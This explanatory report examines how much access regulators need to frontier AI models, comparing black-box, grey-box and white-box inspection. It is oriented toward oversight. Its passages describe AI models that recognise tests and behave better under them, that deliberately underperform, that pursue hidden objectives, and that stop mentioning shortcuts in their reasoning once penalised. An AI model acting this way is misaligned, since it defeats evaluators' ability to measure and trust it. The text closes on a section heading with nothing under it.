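# Regulator access to frontier AI models and their weights, and the cost to intellectual property and security

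## What access to a model means, and how it differs from reporting

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments that oversee these models need to know what the models can do and whether the precautions around them work. They can find out through reporting or inspection. In reporting, the developer, the company that trains and controls the model, gives the regulator information through documents, notices or answers to questions. In inspection, the regulator, or someone acting for it, examines the model or the developer's records directly. Inspection can range from asking the model a few test questions to examining the file that contains it, and disagreement between regulators and developers is mostly about how far inspection needs to go.

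### Weights and the things around them

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The weights are the billions of numbers inside that function. Training repeatedly runs text through the model, measures how poorly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. When training ends, the weights are a file that a computer can copy like any other.

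The source code contains the instructions for training and running the model. An examiner who reads the code without the weights can find out how the model learned, but not what it learned. The training data show what the model had the chance to learn, which is different from what it can do. The finished product adds standing instructions, tools and safety filters to the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call this product a "system" in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. They point out that one model can be part of many systems with quite different risks.

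In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has extra filters that, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs to gain much of its ability). Fable 5 then either refuses or passes the prompt to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5. An examiner who asked Fable 5 biology questions would therefore learn mostly about the filters, while anyone who had the weights would in effect have Mythos 5.

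A copy of the weights is close to a copy of the product. The holder still needs computing power and software to run them, but withholding the software is weak protection. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Substitutes were available online. A copy of the weights does not include filters that run outside the model. It does include refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo them, according to research reviewed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The holder would still lack the developer's staff, data and know-how for building the next model. Nobody can recall a copy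 once it is out, which helps explain why model theft heads Hurel and colleagues' list of security risks.

### What an examiner can do at each depth

With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, so the tests cover only the inputs the examiner thinks to try. A developer can make these tests more informative by supplying a "helpful-only" version, trained without refusals, which shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer can also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, which may show whether a poor result came from inability or from something else.

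Grey-box access also exposes some of the model's internals, most often its token probabilities. The model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. It converts each score into a probability by dividing the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With these probabilities, a tester can work out how likely an answer is even if the model never gives it. For example, if a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 100,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can calculate the probability of that reply directly by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens.

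White-box access lets the examiner study and alter the internals, and the main operations are these:

- Reading activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes an input, shows what the model represents internally, including things it does not write down.
- Computing gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input number or weight would raise or lower some chosen quantity, shows which way to push an input to make the model fail.
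- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examiner's own examples, shows which abilities safety training has hidden without removing them.
- Steering, in which the examiner changes activations while the model is running, shows how behaviour shifts when a given internal representation is weaker or stronger.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what activations can add with the example of a chatbot suspected of pandering to its users' politics. An examiner who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to activations, the examiner can also train a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal state, whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the model has probably not registered the difference, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations without visible pandering. Apollo Research's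 *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) applies similar reasoning to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI, asks for access to activations and for steering that suppresses the recognition.

Papers define "grey-box" and "white-box" access differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning as grey-box unless the examiner also chooses what the training rewards, which makes it white-box. Casper and colleagues exclude all fine-tuning from grey-box access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) put custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models in another category, "outside-the-box", together with source code, logs and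 documents. An agreement that promised a regulator only "grey-box access" could therefore mean several things, so it would be better to list the operations the regulator may perform.

### Deep access without a copy

An examiner can perform every white-box operation without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when the examiner can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, copying is the only thing full white-box access adds. The examiner might work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or sit in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. Secure enclaves, which are protected hardware that hides data from the machine's operator, are another option.

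These arrangements are based on structured access, an idea Shevlane set out in a 2022 chapter. People use a model through a controlled interface that permits some operations and blocks others. Shevlane started from the view that weights are both information, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. An early example was GPT-3, which approved users could access over the internet while OpenAI kept the model. Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse by customers, but the chapter also sketches how outsiders might study a private model. A researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Shevlane added that governments could require developers to allow some minimum level of this research access.

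Shevlane left open how much information can pass through such an interface before it reveals the model, and the question remains difficult. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights probably does little harm, but that certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Keeping the weights on the developer's own systems therefore does not fully protect them.

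### Access, information and time

Besides deep access to a model, an examiner needs information about it and time to examine it, which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate from access. Information covers the training data, how the developer has configured the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. For test results, a developer may provide anything from a bare assurance to the full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave the evaluation group METR something close to a bare assurance, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

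Charnock and colleagues then combine the three aspects into access levels and match these to three standards in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it in practical terms.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and chains of thought | Minimal | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates, low-risk models |
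| AL2 | Grey-box: token probabilities, ordinary fine-tuning | Substantial | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The authors matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they expect the levels to change as practice does. They also warn that more of one aspect of access cannot make up for a lack of another. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) is very hard to find by querying the model, even if the examiner has the whole training set, and a large set of documents is of little use to a team with four days to read it.

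A four-day testing period is realistic. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects such figures from developers' and testers' publications, with AI help and spot checks. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. METR had longer with GPT-5, receiving it four weeks before release and working on it for three weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives between two and three weeks as one developer's longest testing period for an outside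 tester. Most of these tests were too short to qualify as AL1.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce would work inside the company. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its people may use a handful of models, including at least one internal one, for six weeks from early December. They may also read raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and safety documentation. The terms do not mention activations or gradients. On the Charnock scale this pilot would pass AL3 on time and sit well above AL1 on information,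 but its access to the model itself is close to black-box. Transluce says the access is not "employee-level", a phrase OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used in a pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reads the programme as a retreat from that pledge. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, but by early December it said the company had narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

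### Five degrees of access

For a government deciding what access to ask for, who holds the weights matters as much as how deeply the model is tested. These two factors together give five degrees of access.

1. Reports. The developer writes and the regulator reads. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, is the usual example. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. A reader of the card can note the doubt but cannot resolve it.

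2. Documents and staff on demand. The examiner asks for internal records and questions the people who wrote them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on non-public information from developers about how they used and monitored AI internally, although the developers approved what METR could disclose. They also let METR use their most capable internal models, so the exercise reached into the next degree.

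3. Queries to the model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this when they test a model before release.

4. Inspection of internals under the developer's custody. A narrow version is already a commercial service: OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on their own examples while the weights stayed on its servers. A regulator would want activations and gradients as well.

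5. A copy of the weights held by the regulator. Anyone, a regulator included, can already have this for a model whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama 2. For a closed model the developer would have to deliver the file.

White-box study is possible at both the fourth and fifth degrees of access. At the fifth, the examiner no longer relies on the developer's machines or goodwill, but there is a second place from which the weights can leak.

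### Who is asking

The same test means something different depending on whether the developer could have refused it. Independent researchers usually have the least access and work with the released product, where filters can hide the model's capabilities and usage limits can keep the sample too small. Private evaluators such as Apollo and METR often get more access, but by agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that access for outside evaluators still depends on the developer's discretion, and in the Transluce pilot OpenAI decides on each further request. Licensed auditors would be an improvement. American financial auditors must register with a public oversight board and follow its standards, which gives outsiders a reason to trust them, but a licence alone does not oblige any company to grant access.

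Government testing institutes have public money and, in some fields, expertise that private groups lack, but they too can depend on developers' consent. UK AISI had been receiving core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

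A regulator with legal powers can demand access and penalise a refusal, but the published frameworks were not designed for that case. Hurel and colleagues exclude government regulators from their scope, and the Charnock levels measure how much access an evaluator receives, regardless of whether the developer could refuse. For example, a developer might voluntarily give AL3 access to a contractor it has chosen, while a statute might require only AL1.

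## Why company reports and outside queries may not be enough

Reports and test queries are the cheapest ways for a government to learn about a frontier model, and they put few of the developer's secrets at risk. People who want regulators to have more access argue that developers know more than they report, that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and that some properties of a model show only in its internals or after further training. These arguments often appear together, but they support different kinds of access. A regulator worried about unreported facts needs to read records and question staff, and a copy of the weights would hardly help.

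### What developers know and do not report

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which let METR spend eleven weeks of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this speedup, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives its two conditions. The company must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI's contribution, rather than extra computing power, must plausibly explain the change. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project.

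In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026), and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from numbers in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

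According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the acceleration as roughly two than as less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

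METR's own estimate came from a separate, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff was at the company from mid-August to late October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. The internal data covered both main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. Of the five degrees of access, nearly all of this falls under documents and staff on demand.

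The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Speed relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
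| Index, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, so the wider range better reflects how much METR knew. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but called that figure substantially uncertain.

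An outsider with only the released models could have reached a different answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. METR also knew when most Anthropic employees could start using each model, which an outsider cannot learn by querying a released product. Those dates let METR place a model that the company never released on the same timeline as the rest.

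Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR had the right to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust its judgment, which METR called less than ideal.

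The redactions matter less for a regulator than for the public, because an official with a legal duty of confidentiality could see the evidence, as METR did, without any rival learning from it. The terms of METR's access are a bigger worry. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full version.

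Anthropic told the public that the figure was "not yet" two, while METR, with far more data, estimated about two and would not have been surprised by 1.3. A reader of the August report would therefore have had roughly the right picture of the pace, but would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold. A regulator would want to know that in August rather than November. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

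METR's earlier reviews show what an examiner can do with less access. METR (2026) examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report, with some non-public material, and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The evidence was largely a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but requested only minor changes.

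Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. By mid-October six METR employees had desks, company equipment and internal tools at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions. No law had by then compelled an unwilling developer to give this much access, but Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

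### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Anthropic's public report was cautiously worded, but Volkswagen deceived its regulators outright. The case shows how long a manufacturer can hide what it knows from regulators who rely on a standard test. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that recognised the official laboratory test, which follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

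In 2013 a team at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported nitrogen oxide emissions 15 to 35 times the legal limit for one Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times for another. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. Regulators in California and at the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that barely reduced emissions. In September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its next year's models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat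 the laboratory tests. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and some 11 million worldwide.

Nobody needed the source code to catch Volkswagen, although people cite the case in support of opening up AI models. The university team measured the same output as the official test, under conditions that the software did not recognise, and regulators could put pressure on the company because they had the power to withhold approval. Access to the software became useful afterwards, for finding out how the cheating worked and who else was doing it. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, analysed about 900 versions of engine software and detected a possible test-recognising function in more than 400 of them. They also found a different function of this kind in cars from Fiat Chrysler. A method that reads software can cover an entire fleet, rather than the one car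 measured in a road test.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to recognise tests, a language model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it, because its training data contain plenty of writing about AI evaluation and test scenarios often look artificial. By 2026 this evaluation awareness had become common. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Small inconsistencies in a simulated tool's replies or data can be enough to reveal a test.

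UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

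A regulator needs to know how much more often the model suspects a test during tests than in ordinary use, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. The 96% figure is not enough to answer either question. A model that suspected a test all the time would score just as high, even though it could not tell tests from real work. A model can also suspect a test and act exactly as it would otherwise, so the figure does not mean that the model behaved deceptively in 96% of cases, or in any.

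Outside tests can understate how often a model misbehaves in real use if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, an examiner will see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 5% = 0.2% of them. If it is suspicious in only 10% of its real work, the true rate there is 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%, more than twenty times what the examiner saw. More generally, let s be the share of real tasks in which the model suspects a test, p its rate of misbehaviour when suspicious and q the rate when not. With suspicion in tests still at 96%, the test understates the real rate by (0.96 − s) × (q − p). The error disappears if the model is equally suspicious in tests and real work, or if suspicion doesn't change its rate of misbehaviour. Black-box testing alone measures neither s nor the two rates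 well, because the examiner sees almost no cases in which the model is unsuspicious, and no real use.

There are several ways to fill that gap. The examiner can build more realistic tests. The developer can monitor models during training and everyday internal work, as AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI does, and a regulator could ask to see the logs to learn how the models behave outside tests. Only steering that suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested needs white-box access. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported in the system card that some kinds of misbehaviour then became somewhat more frequent. This suggests that part of the model's good conduct had depended on its suspicion that it was being tested. However, steering is imprecise, and changing a model's activations can also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the test.

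The other popular answer has been to read a model's chain of thought, since a model that writes out its plans is easier to check. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. An examiner who saw only that number would have thought the model had improved, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

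This was one accident in one run, and Google described it to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even after the accident, the model still mentioned most of the shortcuts it took, so its written reasoning was not worthless. But the accident shows that the value of a chain of thought depends on how the developer trained the model, which an examiner cannot work out from the text. A regulator who plans to rely on chains of thought should therefore also ask for the training records and ask whether any penalty affected the reasoning, deliberately or by mistake. This requires documents and honest answers, but not access to the weights.

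### What shows only in the internals or under fine-tuning

Testing a model by querying it has a statistical limit. If an examiner tries 1,000 prompts and the model never fails, the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, provided that real prompts resemble the test prompts. The result gives no bound for prompts unlike those in the test, and someone who wants to misuse the model will look for such prompts.

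In early 2024 Casper and colleagues, whose definitions of access appear above, made this their main argument that black-box audits are insufficient. They reviewed existing research and ran no new experiments. They argued that queries give an examiner little general understanding of a system, that explanations based on queries alone can mislead, and that queries often reveal a failure without revealing its cause. Gradients let an examiner search for failures systematically instead of guessing, as a black-box tester must. Auditors then had little experience of using white-box tools on the largest models, so the paper mainly showed what such tools should make possible. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument.

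The clearest evidence that outside queries may not be enough comes from fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from language models by trying to bring that knowledge back in eleven ways. Five changed only the input text, and six changed the model's activations or weights. The best removal methods looked effective against many prompts, yet 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo them. So few steps can hardly teach a model a new subject, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the model.

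Che and colleagues also found that the success rate of tampering with a model predicted the success rate of new kinds of input attack, and was usually higher. Tampering is therefore a useful test even for a closed model that no customer will ever fine-tune. A regulator cannot know which prompts people will invent after release, but if light fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, a clever prompt will probably fail too. The experiments used open models that are small by 2026 standards, and only someone with fine-tuning access to a frontier model can test whether the same relationship holds there.

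UK AISI reached a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their real ability in tests under certain conditions, and another team had to identify those models. Queries did not reliably distinguish them from honest models that were weaker. Classifiers that read the models' activations did better but made mistakes. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task always restored the underperforming models to their full ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The higher score is still useful to a regulator who only wants to know how capable a model can be, but one who wants to accuse a developer of something would need more evidence.

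Finding out what a model is trying to do is harder than finding out what it can do. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test at Anthropic of whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. The researchers gave a model documents describing a long list of invented quirks in the automatic scoring systems used in training, such as higher ratings for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to do whatever it believed those systems would rate highly, even where a user would not want it. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective had three days to investigate the model and explain what was wrong with it.

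In the auditing game, three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. This is real evidence for deep access, and probably the most quoted, but four teams make a small sample, and the design does not separate the benefit of the weights from that of the training data. Searching the data was one of the methods that worked. Another was analysis with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Some successful methods worked entirely through the model's inputs. The game therefore shows that examiners with more access do better, but not how much of the advantage came from the weights. A regulator with only the training data might recover a good part of it.

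### Where queries did as well or better

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, is the strongest evidence on the other side. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, instead of a single planted objective. The behaviours include deferring to users' opinions, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigates each model with tools the researchers give it, so they can change the tools and keep everything else the same.

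The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones in which a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. White-box tools sometimes helped, but less. Tools that performed well on their own often failed to improve the agent's investigations, apparently because producing a useful clue and using it are different skills. White-box methods might be more useful to a trained specialist, who could do more with the same clues than the agent did, but most regulators employ few such specialists and would probably rely on agents too.

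In an earlier study with similar findings, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Auditors who could write the opening words of a model's reply and let it continue did best in most settings, ahead of those who read the model's internals. This counts as black-box access because the auditor works only with text, but some commercial interfaces do not allow it. The black-box auditors also had more freedom than an ordinary customer, with as many queries as they needed and no filters. A regulator could gain a good deal by asking for this kind of access before asking for activations.

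Interpretability, the study of what a model's internals mean, is also less mature than advocates of white-box access sometimes assume. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the steps a model took to reach its answers and said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler classifier at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simpler classifier also reads activations, so the result is evidence against sparse autoencoders, not against using internals in general. These tools can give an examiner evidence to weigh, but a statute that treated their output as reliable measurements would expect too much of them.

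To decide how much access auditors should have, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the system complies with a rule, gathers evidence, and rejects that presumption if the evidence against it is strong enough. More access allows tests that are more likely to catch a system that breaks the rule, but it also puts trade secrets and privacy at greater risk and takes more effort. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it exposes little and gives every auditor a comparable way to test different systems. Any further access, they argue, should depend on the rule being tested.

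Cen and Alur and Casper and colleagues can both be right, although their papers are sometimes read as opposed, because black-box access can be the minimum even if rigorous audits need more. The papers differ on whether a regulator must justify going beyond queries. Under Cen and Alur's scheme, the regulator has to name the rule and explain why queries cannot test it, whereas Casper and colleagues would have any rigorous audit assume that they cannot. After *AuditBench*, Cen and Alur's approach looks easier to defend for most behavioural questions.

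### The questions that need internals today

On this evidence, the best reason to go beyond queries is to find out how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, which examiners can test better by fine-tuning than by prompting. A helpful-only version from the developer would help, but the examiner would have to trust that the developer prepared it well, and it may not reveal abilities that the developer tried to remove rather than teach the model to refuse to use. The developer could also run the fine-tuning itself and report the scores, but the company would again be choosing what to report, so a regulator would at least want to choose the training examples and see the full results.

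The case for giving regulators access to a model's internals is weaker, though growing, when the question is whether its good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Activations and steering provide direct evidence on this, and the 96% figure suggests that ordinary alignment tests are losing their value. But a regulator with logs of real use can compare the model's behaviour in genuine work with its test results before deciding whether steering is necessary.

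Hidden objectives and backdoors are the hardest problems to detect. Access to a model's internals and training data improves an examiner's chances of finding them, but no method available in 2026 can certify that a model has neither. A regulator might reasonably want this white-box access for the most capable models and still not accept a clean result as proof that a model is free of them.

Regulators can answer most of the other questions they might have without access to a model's internals. Records and interviews cover the pace of research, the division of computing power, past incidents and what the developer rewarded or penalised in training. An examiner can test whether the filters on a finished product stop a dangerous request by sending the request.

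## What aviation regulators see, and what they delegate

Aviation regulators have a legal right to examine almost everything about a new airliner, so their practical problem is deciding what to look at. American rules require a manufacturer seeking design approval to let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carry out any inspection, ground test or flight test it needs to judge whether the design complies. A manufacturer that refused could not sell the aircraft. Even so, the FAA itself examines only a small part of most aircraft. It reads documents, witnesses some tests and leaves much of the rest to the manufacturer's employees.

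### From application to production

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every aircraft the company later builds to that design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, and the agency's access changes from phase to phase.

| Phase | What the manufacturer does | What the FAA does | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies | Reviews the application and starts a risk assessment | Reads and listens |
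| Airplane definition | Proposes how to handle unusual features | Sets the certification basis, the list of rules this design must meet | Reads and negotiates |
| Detail definition | Writes a plan for showing compliance with each rule | Judges whether the proposed tests and analyses are sound | Reads and negotiates |
| Build | Describes its factory and quality system | Audits the factory | Visits the site |
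| Test | Supplies engineering data and safety assessments; runs ground and flight tests | Checks compliance, inspects prototypes, oversees flight tests | Reads, witnesses and examines the aircraft |
| Certification | Completes the remaining findings and the flight manual | Confirms that the design meets every requirement and issues the type certificate | Reads |
| Production | Shows that it can build aircraft that match the design | Scrutinises manufacturing controls and issues a production certificate | Reads records and inspects the factory |

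The FAA's own pilots and engineers also fly the aircraft during the test phase. By then, the agency has decided which features to examine closely, based largely on the manufacturer's briefings and plans. When a feature is new or does not fit the existing rules, FAA staff can open an issue paper, a formal record of how the agency and the company settle the matter. Staff must close every issue paper before the agency grants the certificate, but they may never open one for a feature that nobody flags as new.

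The FAA says certification usually takes five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for a major change to an existing one.

### Reviewing flight software

Flight software is the closest thing in an aircraft to an AI model, and the FAA reviews it without taking it away. Most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from RTCA, a nonprofit that writes aviation standards. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst result of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code releases a brake when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, the tests must vary each condition separately.

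The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describe how the agency's staff should check this work. Staff mainly check samples. An examiner might pick one requirement for the aircraft and trace it through the software requirements, design, source code and compiled code to the test cases and results. A break in that chain suggests the company's process is unreliable, and the examiner can then look further. Examiners also read quality-assurance records, interview engineers and watch them work. They can do some of this remotely, but at the manufacturer's or supplier's site they can also use the company's tools and test equipment.

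DO-178C requires the company to submit at least three documents: a plan, an index identifying the exact version of the software, and a summary of what the company did. The source code is part of the approved design, but it can stay in the company's own controlled library. The FAA checks the procedure for archiving and retrieving it. Before an official test, an inspector confirms that the files came from that library, that engineers followed the approved steps for building and loading them, and that the version numbers and data-integrity checks match in the equipment. The agency can then connect the software it reviewed to the software on the aircraft without keeping a copy.

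This arrangement combines two of the five degrees of access, documents and staff on demand and inspection under the developer's custody. The FAA decides how much to use that access. Under the guidelines, the number of reviews, "if any", depends on the software's level, its novelty, the company's experience and the availability of authorised delegates, who can carry out the reviews in the agency's place.

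### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

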